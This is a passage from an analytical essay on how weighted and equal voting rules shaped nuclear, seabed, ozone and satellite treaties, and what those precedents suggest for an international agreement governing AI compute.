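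Elected seats also count in these votes. Iran International reported that before an earlier resolution on Iran in November 2024, the Iranian foreign minister called his counterparts in Brazil, South Africa, Bangladesh, Algeria, Burkina Faso and Pakistan, all Board members. This suggests he thought their votes mattered, not only those of the great powers.

But a clear finding did not lead to orderly enforcement. Israel attacked Iran the day after the June 2025 vote, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites later that month. A wider war began on 28 February 2026. In May, Iran still had not let inspectors into the sites bombed the previous June, according to AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026). The attacks make it harder to persuade other governments that admitting inspectors will keep them safe.

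Equal votes also don't guarantee equal treatment. In 2004 South Korea, an American ally, admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a small amount of uranium. The Board expressed serious concern but did not report the country to the Council. Iran has often complained of a double standard, though the cases differ because South Korea disclosed the work itself and cooperated with inspectors. The five recognised nuclear powers have never faced such a finding, because the inspections they accept are voluntary and do not cover their weapons. The Board's record therefore shows little about whether powerful states obey a body of equals when the rules hurt them.

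### The 1967 cut-off

The NPT, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, gives its members unequal duties. A state counts as a nuclear-weapon state if it exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualified, the same five states that hold permanent seats on the Security Council. They promised not to help others acquire nuclear weapons and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members renounced nuclear weapons and agreed to inspections, in return for a right to civilian nuclear technology.

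A realist would expect these terms to attract powerful states, and they did attract the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, which had shaped them. France and China also had privileged status but did not join until 1992. Like Britain and France at the UN, they kept their weapons whether they took part or not, so the privilege gave them little reason to join sooner.

Most weak states also accepted the terms. The treaty now has 191 parties by AP's count, which usually includes North Korea. Several of them gave up nuclear weapons. South Africa dismantled its six bombs and joined in 1991 with the lower status of a non-nuclear-weapon state. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan returned the Soviet warheads on their territory to Russia. Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic warheads, although Russia controlled the launch codes. It gave up the warheads in exchange for money, reactor fuel and a promise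 from Russia, the United States and Britain to respect its borders, but it got no extra votes. Russia broke that promise in 2014, when it seized Crimea. A state can therefore make large sacrifices to keep unequal terms, and the powerful state on the other side may still break its commitments.

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and all three have nuclear weapons. India has long objected that the treaty permanently divides states into those that may have the bomb and those that may not. It first tested a device in 1974, seven years after the cut-off for counting as a nuclear-weapon state. The cut-off did not stop India from building a bomb, but it made joining later almost impossible, since India would have had to disarm. India still has a seat on the IAEA Board as one of the technically advanced states, even though the treaty does not recognise it as a nuclear-weapon state.

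Any party may leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 1993, suspended the withdrawal a day before it took effect, and left in January 2003. It had received access to civilian technology as a member and used its reactor to make plutonium for bombs. In the worked bargain, a right to withdraw reassured the strong party but allowed it to leave as soon as the rules worked against it. North Korea was weak by most measures and used the right in much the same way. The other parties have never agreed on whether its withdrawal was valid.

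In 1995 the non-nuclear states had their best chance to demand more. The treaty was due to run for 25 years, after which a majority of its parties would decide whether to extend it for a fixed period or permanently. Each party had one vote, and the nuclear powers badly wanted a permanent extension. They got it without a formal vote, once a majority clearly supported it. In return they accepted a stronger review process, a resolution on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and a 1996 deadline for completing a treaty to ban all nuclear tests. Negotiators met the deadline, but the test ban has never taken effect, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it.

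By agreeing to a permanent extension, the non-nuclear states gave up the one occasion when the nuclear powers needed their votes. A series of shorter extensions would have let them ask every few years whether the nuclear powers had kept their promises. But the treaty could then have lapsed during a crisis, and many of them valued it because it stopped their neighbours from building bombs.

### The 2026 Review Conference

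The parties review the NPT about every five years and adopt a final document only if nobody objects, so Malta has the same veto over it as the United States. They last adopted one in 2010 (Jiji Press, *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document*, 2026). The 2015 conference failed over a proposed meeting on the Middle East, and the 2022 conference failed over Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant.

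The 2026 conference ended on 22 May in the same way. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, reported that the main obstacle was a sentence in the final draft saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Diplomats told them that the United States insisted on the sentence, while Iran refused it and wanted the text to condemn the attacks on its nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, never put the draft to the delegates, because he could see they would not agree.

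The five nuclear powers quarrelled openly over arsenals and testing, but they worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports that the draft also lost a direct call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START, their last treaty limiting strategic weapons, which had expired in February. The other states won at least one argument, keeping a passage in support of the test ban that the United States had tried to delete. But the consensus rule allowed any determined state to keep a sentence out, and the draft shrank from 13 pages to eight. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) argues that the non-nuclear states' engagement can only do so much if the five "are not listening".

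The NPT remains in force, although recent review conferences have failed to agree on a final document, and its record on disarmament is mixed. The number of nuclear warheads in the world fell from about 70,000 in 1986 to 12,241 in January 2025, around 90% of them American or Russian. Most of the reduction came from agreements between Washington and Moscow and from the end of the Cold War, and it is hard to say how much the NPT contributed. The 1967 terms may have helped to stop proliferation without doing much to restrain the states they favoured.

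### The ban treaty

Many non-nuclear states concluded that they would never get disarmament from a process the nuclear powers could block. In December 2016 they used their majority in the General Assembly to call a separate conference under Assembly rules, which allow decisions by a two-thirds vote. On 7 July 2017 the conference adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by 122 votes to 1. The Netherlands, a NATO member, voted against, and Singapore abstained. None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part.

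The treaty, which took effect in January 2021, bans its members from developing, testing, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. It had 75 parties and another 26 signatories by the end of November 2026, according to UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026), up from 73 parties in March 2025. Austria, Ireland and Malta have joined, but no NATO member has, and Italy did not even send an observer to the 2025 meeting, as MeteoWeb's *La riunione del TPNW respinge le armi* (2025) reported.

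For a realist, this is the clearest example of equal votes producing a rule that binds only states that never intended to break it. No member had to destroy a weapon to comply. But it is a weaker test of the voting rule than it looks, because the nuclear powers object to the ban itself and would have refused it under any rule. A veto would have kept them in the negotiations, but it would not have produced a ban that they obeyed. It would probably have prevented the treaty or reduced it to the kind of text that the NPT conference failed to adopt in 2026.

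The treaty's defenders mostly agree that it will not disarm anyone soon. They want it to make nuclear weapons shameful, so that it becomes harder for governments to justify keeping them and for banks to finance them. At the 2025 meeting, the parties declared that nuclear deterrence depends on a risk that threatens everyone's survival. They also plan to help victims and clean up contaminated land, which matters to Kazakhstan, the site of more than 450 Soviet nuclear tests (The Astana Times, *Kazakhstan Leads Global Push for Nuclear Disarmament in New York*, 2025). These duties do not depend on the nuclear powers' agreement, and neither the NPT nor the IAEA Statute contains anything like them.

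The treaty banning anti-personnel landmines offers some support for the claim about norms. The United States, Russia and China never joined it, but the United States largely stopped using and exporting the mines for many years. The norm has since weakened. The United States agreed to send mines to Ukraine in 2024, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left the treaty because they fear Russia. If fear of invasion can undo a norm against landmines, a norm against nuclear weapons would probably be even harder to maintain during a crisis.

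The first review conference of the ban treaty opened in New York on 30 November 2026, with South Africa presiding and a five-year action plan to negotiate. South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, denied that international tensions justify delay, according to Africanews' *South Africa says global tensions 'no reason' to slow down nuclear disarmament* (2026). VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference* reported that members described the treaty as a complement to the NPT. The treaty's value is still uncertain after almost six years in force. Norms can take decades to work, but nuclear arsenals are expected to grow, and the treaty's defenders would have a stronger case if they could name a decision by a nuclear power that the treaty had changed.

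### How AI differs from nuclear technology

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an inspection agency for AI and an agreement that would let only states with certified AI rules import advanced chips. The AI supply chain would be easier to control than the nuclear one. Belfield notes that each sensitive nuclear good under export control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. Members could therefore cut off a state that broke the rules without winning a vote on punishment, provided the few states that host those manufacturers agreed.

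In other ways the comparison fails. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to less than 5%, while bombs normally need around 90%, so a state can give up the bomb and keep nearly all the civilian benefits. But the chips that train a dangerous model also run search engines and translate hospital records. A body with power over chips would have power over a large part of its members' economies, so states would have much more to fear from losing a vote in it than on the IAEA Board.

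Companies also matter far more in AI than in nuclear weapons. Governments own the world's nuclear weapons and can promise to dismantle them, while most advanced chips belong to private firms, which can lobby against a treaty, challenge it in court or move work to another country. The IAEA has no seats for companies and has never much needed them, because its members usually own or license the reactors on their territory. In an AI body, an American delegate could vote for a shutdown that the American government then had trouble carrying out.

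Oppenheimer's idea of spreading the dangerous plants evenly would also be hard to apply to AI. Most AI compute is in the United States, so an American government that took control of the data centres on its soil would gain an enormous lead. Members would have to move much of the world's computing power to other countries before an even spread could protect anyone.

A cut-off date would become outdated much faster in an AI treaty than it has in nuclear control. The number of nuclear-armed states has grown only from five to nine in the almost sixty years since 1967, so the states that had exploded a bomb by then still belong to a small group. Belfield expects that by 2030 a company could train a model with about 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Suppose an AI treaty gave special rights to every state whose companies had trained a model of GPT-4's size before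 2024. By 2030, those rights could be based on training runs that used a ten-thousandth of the compute of the largest one. It would also be harder to check which states had met the deadline, because outsiders often have to estimate how much compute went into a model, whereas seismographs around the world can detect a bomb test.

Designating members every year, as the IAEA does for its Board, would in principle suit AI better, because the body could drop a state that had fallen behind. But the leading states on the IAEA Board have returned year after year, and they help choose the next Board. A formula based on measured compute would give leading states less room to keep themselves on the board, but the members would first have to agree on the formula.

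## Two treaties that changed their voting rules: the deep seabed and the ozone layer

The deep seabed and ozone layer treaties both changed their voting rules to bring in states that had stayed out. The seabed treaty gave industrial countries more power in 1994, and most of them joined, though the United States did not. The ozone treaty gave industrial countries less power in 1990, when its members stopped counting votes by consumption of the harmful chemicals, and India and China joined soon afterwards. Both treaties ended up with a form of double majority.

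### Part XI and the states that refused it

Part XI of the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea declared the seabed beyond national jurisdiction the common heritage of mankind. The main resource there was manganese nodules, small lumps of rock that also contain nickel, copper and cobalt. An International Seabed Authority would license mining and share out the proceeds. Each member would have one vote in the Authority's Assembly, and a 36-member Council would make the main decisions about mining.

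A company that wanted to mine would have to propose two sites, and the Authority would keep one for developing countries or for its own mining company, the Enterprise. Members would finance the Enterprise's first mine. Companies would have to sell the Enterprise their technology on fair terms if it could not buy similar equipment elsewhere. A ceiling on production would protect countries that mined the same metals on land. After some years of mining, a review conference could change these rules, and a change that three quarters of the members ratified would bind the rest.

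Governments adopted the Convention in April 1982 by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States voted against it. Britain and West Germany abstained and did not sign, while France and Japan signed but put off ratifying. President Reagan objected to both the voting rule and the matters on which members would vote. He complained that the United States would not have a decision-making role that reflected its interests, and he opposed the forced sale of technology, the limits on production and the possibility that amendments would bind the country without the Senate's consent.

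The United States had already prepared an alternative. A 1980 law, the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act, let the government license American companies to mine in international waters, on the theory that mining there is a freedom of the high seas. Several other industrial countries passed similar laws and agreed with the United States to respect each other's claims. But metal prices fell, and nobody mined under these laws.

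The industrial states' absence hurt the treaty more. By July 1994, 61 states had ratified the Convention, nearly all of them developing countries, according to the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission to the Council* (1994). That was enough for it to take effect in November. Its members would then have had to pay for the Authority and a mining company without the richest countries, and with almost none of the technology. The industrial states could therefore threaten the treaty by staying out.

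### Blocking power for groups

After four years of consultations, governments adopted the *Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (1994), which prevails over Part XI where the two conflict. The Agreement keeps a Council of 36 members and divides most of them into voting chambers. A substantive decision needs the support of two thirds of the members voting, and it fails if a majority in any chamber opposes it.

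| Group on the Council | Seats | Votes needed to block |
|---|---|---|
| Large consumers or importers of the metals | 4 | 3 |
| Largest investors in seabed mining | 4 | 3 |
| Major exporters of the metals from mines on land | 4 | 3 |
| Developing states with special interests (6 seats), and those elected by region (among 18 seats) | up to 24 | a majority of the developing states |
| The whole Council | 36 | 13 |

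The last column assumes that all members vote. The special interests include those of landlocked countries, islands, the least developed states and states with large populations. The 1982 text had already reserved seats for the same five categories, so the important change was to let a small group block decisions. For example, three large consumers can now stop a decision that the other 33 members support.

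The Agreement also reserves one of the four consumer seats for the state that had the largest economy on the day the Convention took effect, which was the United States. The United States would keep the right to this seat even if China's economy overtook its own. The Agreement fixes a ranking from 1994 much as the UN Charter fixes one from 1945, but the seat carries far less power than a permanent seat on the Security Council. To block an ordinary decision, the United States would need two of the three other consumers to vote with it. It could block a decision alone only where the Convention requires consensus, as it does for the rules on sharing mining revenue.

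Approving a mining plan is easier than most other decisions. If the Authority's technical commission recommends a plan, the Council must approve it unless two thirds of its members, including a majority in each chamber, vote to reject it. Two of the four investors can therefore save a plan that the other 34 members want to stop. If the Council does not act within 60 days, the plan normally passes. The drafters seem to have worried more that a majority would refuse licences than that it would grant too many.

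The Agreement also changed the substance of the treaty. It cancelled the duty to finance the Enterprise, the compulsory sale of technology, the old production limits and the review conference. Companies that had spent at least $30 million on exploration could count as qualified without further proof. The mining countries gained control over whether the Agreement took effect, because 40 states had to accept it, including at least seven of those that had pioneered seabed mining, five of them developed countries.

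### Who joined after 1994

In 1994, Australia's ambassador told the UN General Assembly that the Agreement would create the conditions for universal participation (*General Assembly Official Records, Forty-eighth Session, 100th Meeting*). Participation did become nearly universal. Australia and Germany joined that year, France, Japan and China in 1996, and Russia and Britain in 1997. The Convention had 130 parties by November 1998, and the Authority had 172 members by 2026.

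This is some of the best evidence for the realist prediction about participation. Industrial states refused to join a body in which developing countries could outvote them, then joined when they could block its decisions. But they had also shed almost all the expensive obligations that such a vote could have imposed on them. A British government that disliked financing the Enterprise might have joined in 1997 even under the old voting rule, because that duty was gone. The Cold War had also ended, and many developing countries had become more favourable to markets, as the Agreement's preamble acknowledges. The industrial countries' decision to join therefore fits the realist argument but doesn't show that they needed the extra voting power.

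It is harder to explain why the United States stayed out, since it got a reserved seat, a chamber that could block decisions and most of the changes Reagan had asked for. President Clinton signed the Agreement in July 1994 and sent it to the Senate. The United States applied it provisionally and took part in the Authority until November 1998, when the time limit on provisional membership ran out. This fits badly with Forethought's suggestion that the United States stayed out because developing countries would not agree to weighted voting.

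The more plausible explanation for the United States staying out of the Convention is that its constitution requires two thirds of the senators voting to approve a treaty. The Senate's foreign relations committee backed the Convention in 2004 and 2007, but the full Senate never voted on it. In 2012, 34 senators said they would vote against it, which was enough to defeat it. The Clinton, George W. Bush and Obama administrations all wanted to join, so the terms were acceptable to the government that would have held the seat.

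A realist can reply that the 34 senators also wanted more control than the Agreement offered, and some did complain that the United States could be outvoted. But many objected to paying royalties to an international body or to accepting its authority at all, and more votes would probably not have satisfied them. The two-thirds rule doesn't stop every treaty, since the Senate approved the ozone treaty in 1988 by 83 votes to none. But it does let a determined minority block one, so a negotiator who offers the United States a better seat may satisfy the president and still lose the Senate vote.

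The United States also had little to lose by staying out. The Convention's navigation rules matter more to its navy than seabed nodules do, and Washington treats most of those rules as customary law that applies to every country. The United States could therefore get much of what it valued in the Convention without joining. The Convention also did not require its members to cut off trade with outsiders.

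### Licences outside the Authority

In April 2025 President Trump ordered his government to speed up licences for seabed mining, including in international waters. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which is in charge of the licences, changed its rules in January 2026 to let companies apply for exploration and mining together, according to PJ Media's *Trump Put Seabed Mining on the Fast Track* (2026). The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied through its American subsidiary for about 65,000 square kilometres of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico. Its first application, in April 2025, covered about 25,000 square kilometres, according to Canadian Mining Journal's *TMC scores regulatory win in race to mine Pacific seafloor*.

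By late November 2026 NOAA had not granted that application. It expected to decide by mid-December whether to certify it. Certification would allow an environmental review to begin, but not mining. In May the agency had certified the company's application to explore a separate area of about 122,000 square kilometres (Investing News Network's *NOAA Approves TMC's Second Deep-Sea Mining License* (2026)). Conservation groups sued in September over a certification of this kind, arguing that the agency had withheld documents from the public (the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026), a statement by one of the plaintiffs). The leases that Washington awarded in November, by contrast, cover 31.5 million acres of American federal waters, where the Authority has no jurisdiction (Tomassoni's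 *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases* (2026)).

The Authority has struggled to respond. Its members ended their annual session in July 2026 without agreeing on rules for commercial mining, and more than 45 countries now want a moratorium, according to blue News' *Deep-sea mining* (2026). Its technical commission is investigating two subsidiaries of The Metals Company, which are exploration contractors sponsored by Nauru and Tonga. The inquiry began largely because their parent company had turned to American law, according to A&O Shearman's *Deep Sea Mining In 2026* (2026). In July a tribunal ordered the Authority to give the two contractors the information they had requested and a fair procedure, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *ITLOS Seabed Disputes Chamber Grants Provisional Measures In Landmark Case* (2026). The Metals Company has so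 far kept its contracts with the Authority while preparing to mine without the Authority's approval.

An American licence may still be worth less than it seems, because the Convention forbids members to recognise rights to seabed minerals acquired outside the Authority. That could make the minerals harder to insure, finance or sell. The Metals Company is considering processing plants abroad as well as in the United States, so a member state with a suitable refinery could refuse the minerals. If enough members refused, the Authority would have some leverage over the United States, which has never joined. If they bought the minerals anyway, the United States would have shown that a strong state can ignore the treaty without serious consequences.

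The seabed case provides little evidence about compliance. China, Japan and the European members have followed the Authority's rules, but nobody has yet mined the deep seabed commercially, so following them has required little sacrifice.

### Votes by consumption

The ozone layer protects living things from ultraviolet light. In the 1970s chemists found that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy it. The 1987 Montreal Protocol required its members to cut their consumption of the main CFCs to half the 1986 level by the end of the 1990s. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person could delay this by ten years.

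The members could also tighten the cuts without negotiating a new treaty. The original *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, as printed by the European Communities in 1988, required them to seek consensus first. If that failed, two thirds of the parties voting could pass an adjustment, provided they represented at least half of the parties' total consumption. The adjustment bound every party after six months, including those that had voted against it. Few treaties let a majority impose new limits on the industries of a great power. Adding a new chemical was harder and required an amendment that individual states had to ratify.

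The United States and the European Community together used more than half of the world's CFCs, so they could block any adjustment if they voted together. The rule also made the treaty hard to weaken, because the 50% cut would apply automatically unless two thirds of the parties, representing two thirds of consumption, voted to stop it. A few large consumers could keep the cut in place even if every other party voted to stop it.

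This was close to a vote weighted by compute, since the states that used the most of the dangerous product had the most say over limiting it. The weights also reflected only consumption at the time. Developing countries used roughly 15% of the world's CFCs in 1986, so together they could not make up half of consumption, even though the treaty's success depended on how much they would consume later.

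### What India and China could threaten

India and China had about two billion people and used very little of the chemicals per person. Neither had joined the Protocol, so its limits did not bind them. If they had reached 0.3 kilograms per person, the most that the treaty allowed developing members, they would have used 600,000 tonnes a year. The whole world used about a million tonnes in 1986, of which the industrial countries used perhaps 850,000. Halving the industrial countries' use would have saved about 425,000 tonnes. India and China could therefore have undone the entire cut even while staying within the limit for developing members.

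India and China's threat was also believable. To carry it out, they needed only to sell more refrigerators to their own people, which they already planned to do. CFC technology was old, and both countries could produce the chemicals without much help from abroad. In the worked bargain, by contrast, bloc A would have hurt itself by carrying out its chip embargo.

India and China had a moral argument too. Industrial countries had caused most of the damage and now wanted poorer ones to pay for more expensive substitutes. The plan to sell refrigerators was not meant to hurt anyone, so it would pass the test for threats proposed in one of the online essays on bargaining. But Rawls's objection to rewarding threat advantage still partly applies, because a small country with an equally good claim to help, but no prospect of using many CFCs, could not have bargained as hard.

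At a meeting in London in June 1990, the parties created a Multilateral Fund to secure developing countries' cooperation by covering their extra cost of giving up the chemicals. They set its budget for the first three years at $160 million, rising to $240 million if India and China joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

The parties changed the voting rule at the same meeting. UNEP's *The London Amendment (1990)* (1990) drops the requirement that the parties in favor account for half of consumption. An adjustment still needs two thirds of the parties voting, but these must now include a majority of the developing parties covered by the ten-year delay and a majority of the others. Decisions about the Fund follow the same rule, so donors need the consent of most recipients to change its terms, and recipients need the consent of most donors to raise contributions.

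The parties also set up an Executive Committee to run the Fund, with seven members from each group. Several donors would have preferred the World Bank to manage the money, because votes there depend largely on financial shares. The Bank helped carry out projects, but the Fund did not adopt its voting rule.

The London Amendment gave developing countries a further safeguard by stating that their ability to comply will depend on whether the promised money and technology arrive. A developing country can notify the other parties that it cannot meet its obligations because they have not arrived, and any non-compliance procedures against it then stop until the parties have considered its case. India and China would lose leverage by closing their factories, as bloc A would by scrapping data centres, but this clause let them keep some of it after joining.

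### Who a double majority protects

The new rule's separate majorities also protect industrial countries, so the rule is not simply a victory of equality over power. The Protocol now has 198 parties, about 147 of them developing. If all of them vote, any 67 can block an adjustment by denying it a two-thirds majority. Developing countries would need 74 votes to block it through a majority in their own group, so the separate majority gives them no additional protection. The industrial group has about 51 members, so 26 of them can block a decision that all the other parties support.

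In general, requiring a separate majority within a group adds protection to a two-thirds rule only if that group has less than two thirds of the members. As more developing countries joined, the London formula came to protect mainly the rich minority. The United States and the European Community lost the ability to block decisions with their consumption alone. They now need about two dozen industrial countries to vote with them, which is much easier for the European Union, with its 27 member states, than for the United States.

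The seabed Agreement protects its minorities in a similar way. Forethought notes that commodity organisations also commonly combine trade-based votes with separate groups of members. Such a rule is attractive partly because both sides can claim success. Developing countries can point to an equal vote for each state, while rich countries know that the majority cannot impose costs on them without their collective consent.

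### Seats, money or trade penalties

The powerful states joined the Montreal Protocol early and stayed in it, and every UN member eventually ratified it. The parties have eliminated nearly all production and use of the chemicals it originally covered, and scientists expect the ozone layer to recover around the middle of the century.

The new voting rule is the least likely explanation for this success. The parties have decided by consensus, and in London they agreed to end the use of the main CFCs by 2000 while the old voting rule, based on consumption, was still in force. The amendment replacing that rule took effect only in August 1992, and that November the parties brought the industrial countries' deadline forward to 1996. The *Montreal Protocol Handbook* records adjustments at both meetings under the same article. The new rule seems to have made little difference to how fast the parties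 could act. The seats on the Fund's committee probably mattered more, because they gave recipients some control over whether donors kept their promises.

Money clearly mattered to India and China. The parties had set aside $80 million for them in case they joined, and both joined within two years. But the Fund cannot explain every phase-out. Taiwan phased out CFCs on much the same schedule as the industrial countries, even though it has no seat and cannot draw on the Fund because the United Nations does not recognise it as a state.

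Taiwan had good reason to fear trade penalties. The Protocol required members to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members, and later imports of products that contained them, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. The London Amendment added a ban, starting in 1993, on exporting the chemicals to non-members. A non-member could avoid some of these bans if the members found that it was following the rules. The amendment also treated a state as a non-member for any chemical whose controls it had not accepted, so a member that rejected new limits could lose part of its trade.

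These penalties grew stronger with every new member, because outsiders had fewer countries left to trade with. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett argued that the trade restrictions did much to make participation universal, and that the payments were necessary to make the deal acceptable to poor countries. This seems to be the best account of the evidence. Countries with few factories needed imports, and exporters such as Taiwan needed foreign markets, but India and China had large home markets and could hold out for money.

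The Protocol also provides better evidence on compliance than most of the other treaties, because it made members close factories. Industrial countries largely did so, though good substitutes and the support of some large chemical companies made it cheaper than many had feared. When compliance cost more, the record was mixed. Russia missed the 1996 deadline and closed its last CFC plants around the end of 2000, with foreign money and under restrictions on its exports. The United States, whose strawberry and tomato growers relied on the pesticide methyl bromide, obtained large exemptions when that chemical's deadline arrived in 2005. It had no extra votes, but the other parties accommodated it rather than risk a confrontation.

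Outsiders could also check compliance from a distance. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan detected a rise in emissions of a banned CFC after 2013, and a 2019 study by Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced much of it to eastern China. Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell. Discovering the breach required no committee vote. Nobody can detect a secret AI training run through air monitoring, however.

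### The power to spoil an AI agreement

India and China got better terms because they could undo what the treaty's members achieved if they stayed outside it. Realists usually measure leverage by what a state has already built, but this kind depends on what a state could build if nobody paid it not to or stopped it, so even a poor state can have a great deal. Realists should therefore accept that some states with very little compute may deserve attention, and money, in the negotiations.

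For AI, a likely spoiler is a country that offers to host data centres outside the agreement. By Stanford HAI's estimate, 1% of the world's AI compute is equivalent to about 171,000 H100 chips. xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis opened in 2024 with 100,000 chips and was then among the largest in the world. If votes were allocated by compute, a state with 1% of the world's compute would have only 1% of the votes, but it could host a training run large enough to break a strict cap, and companies could train there to avoid the cap.

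Such a country would still be weaker than India and China were in 1990. It could not make advanced chips, so a ban on chip sales to non-members, like the one Belfield proposes, would probably work faster than the ozone treaty's trade penalties. The ban would work less well against China, which makes some of its own chips, or against a country that already had a large stock of them. Copies of a trained model are even harder to stop at a border, and training may become cheap enough that a much smaller data centre can do serious harm.

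Drawing on the ozone treaty, members could also offer host countries cheap access to approved AI systems, pay for inspectors, and let donors and recipients run the fund with equal numbers of seats. If the promised access did not arrive, a host could suspend some of its obligations while the members considered its complaint. General decisions could require a double majority, meaning the consent of most compute-rich states and most of the others. If only two or three states counted as compute-rich, each would have close to a veto, so the drafters would need to decide how much compute puts a state in that group.

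They would also need a way to move states between groups. China still counts as a developing country under the Montreal Protocol, although its economy is far larger than it was in 1990.

Giving better terms to states that could undermine an agreement may encourage states to acquire more power to do so. The ozone treaty created this risk by letting developing countries calculate their later cuts from their average consumption in 1995–97, up to 0.3 kilograms per person. A country that increased its consumption before then could start its cuts from a higher level. If an AI agreement offered better terms to states with larger data centres, some might build them before signing. An early cut-off date would reduce that incentive, but it would also favour the states that had already built the most.

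Countries that lack the power to undermine an agreement can still benefit if concessions go to a whole group. Most of the developing countries that drew on the Multilateral Fund could never have threatened the ozone layer by themselves. They received the same kind of help as India and China because the fund paid the costs of compliance regardless of a country's power to undermine the treaty. Malawi could gain from an AI agreement in the same way, but only if India, or another state that the compute-rich countries could not ignore, first bargained for the whole group.

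## Votes by investment: Intelsat and the proposal to copy it for AGI

Within three years of adopting the ozone treaty, its members agreed to stop counting votes by consumption. Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites, tied votes to use of the network for much longer, and the United States began with a majority. In January 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill proposed a similar body to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), again with an American majority. The United States gave up its Intelsat majority within nine years, yet remained a member until the members privatised the organisation in 2001. This weakens what looks like the realist's best case, an organisation that succeeded with votes that followed leverage from the start.

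### An American majority, held by a company

In the early 1960s the United States led the world in communications satellites and had the only rockets its allies could have used to launch them. President Kennedy wanted a quick success in the space race and a network that would carry American influence to poor countries. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), his government also worried about AT&T, which handled almost all international calls from the United States. AT&T planned its own satellite network, which would probably have served only rich countries. In 1962 Congress provided for a new company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), to build a global network with foreign partners. Comsat started in February 1963 as a privately owned company with a public mandate (COMSAT 1978). Telephone carriers and the general public each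 owned half the shares and had six directors, and the president appointed three more.

The United States kept the United Nations and developing countries out of the talks because it wanted weighted votes and expected them to want one vote per country. The European governments negotiated as a bloc, so the Americans insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight. The parties based votes on each country's expected use of the satellites, which they estimated from its international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American share because of calls to places such as Hawaii and Guam.

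The interim agreement of August 1964, printed in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), gave the United States 61% of the votes. Britain had 8.4%, France and West Germany 6.1% each, and 15 others shared the rest. Comsat cast the American votes and also managed the satellites on everyone's behalf. Later members could have at most 17% between them, and the original shares would shrink in proportion to make room, so the American share could not fall below about 50.6%. (Forethought gives the initial share as 60.1%, but the cap would then have let it fall just below half.)

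If the governing committee could not agree unanimously, Comsat could settle ordinary matters alone. On 14 listed matters, including budgets, contracts and the type of satellite, it needed another 12.5 points from other members. Britain and either France or West Germany could together supply these. The Europeans could also block such a decision by voting together, because they held 30.5 points and the only other members, Canada, Australia and Japan, held 8.5. But for some of these matters, the requirement dropped after 60 days to 8.5 points, exactly what those three countries held. Europe could therefore delay a launch contract for two months but could not stop it if Comsat and all three countries supported it. In practice the committee made most of its decisions unanimously, so it is hard to say how much these thresholds mattered.

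European governments had considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they lacked the technology, so in the terms of the worked bargain their fallback was low. The United States needed some cooperation too, because other countries had to allow ground stations on their soil, and an international body with one vote per country allocated radio frequencies. In return for accepting an American majority, the allies mainly got a promise to renegotiate. Both sides expected the American lead to shrink, so the United States traded later influence for control over the early choices. It used that control to get satellites in a high, fixed position over the equator, which poor countries could use with fairly cheap ground stations.

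### How the majority ended

Talks on permanent terms began in 1969. The interim agreement would stay in force until new terms replaced it, so if the talks had failed, the American majority would have continued. The United States nonetheless accepted a much smaller role. The agreement that set up the permanent Intelsat (1971) took effect in 1973 and based each member's investment share on its actual use of the satellites. No member could cast more than 40% of the votes on the Board of Governors, and the other governors divided any excess equally. Comsat had to hand over management of the system by 1979.

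A substantive proposal passed the Board if at least four governors who together held two thirds of the votes approved it, or if all but three governors did, whatever their shares. Suppose there were 20 governors and the United States had 40% of the votes. To pass a proposal by the first route, it would need at least three other governors with another 26.7% between them. To block one, it would also need three others, even the three with the smallest shares, because 17 governors could pass the proposal by the second route. Under the interim terms, the United States had been able to block a decision alone.

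Intelsat also had two bodies with one vote per member. Governments sat in the Assembly of Parties, while the ministries and companies that held the shares sat in the Meeting of Signatories. Forethought describes voting in the Meeting of Signatories as weighted, but the treaty gives each signatory one vote. The Assembly could decide on treaty amendments but could only make recommendations on general policy. The Meeting of Signatories set general rules on charges and access, following recommendations from the Board.

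Poor countries probably gained more from a treaty clause that required Intelsat to charge every user the same rate for the same type of service than from these votes. When competition later forced prices down on busy routes between rich countries, prices also fell in developing countries because of this clause. They would otherwise have been much higher there.

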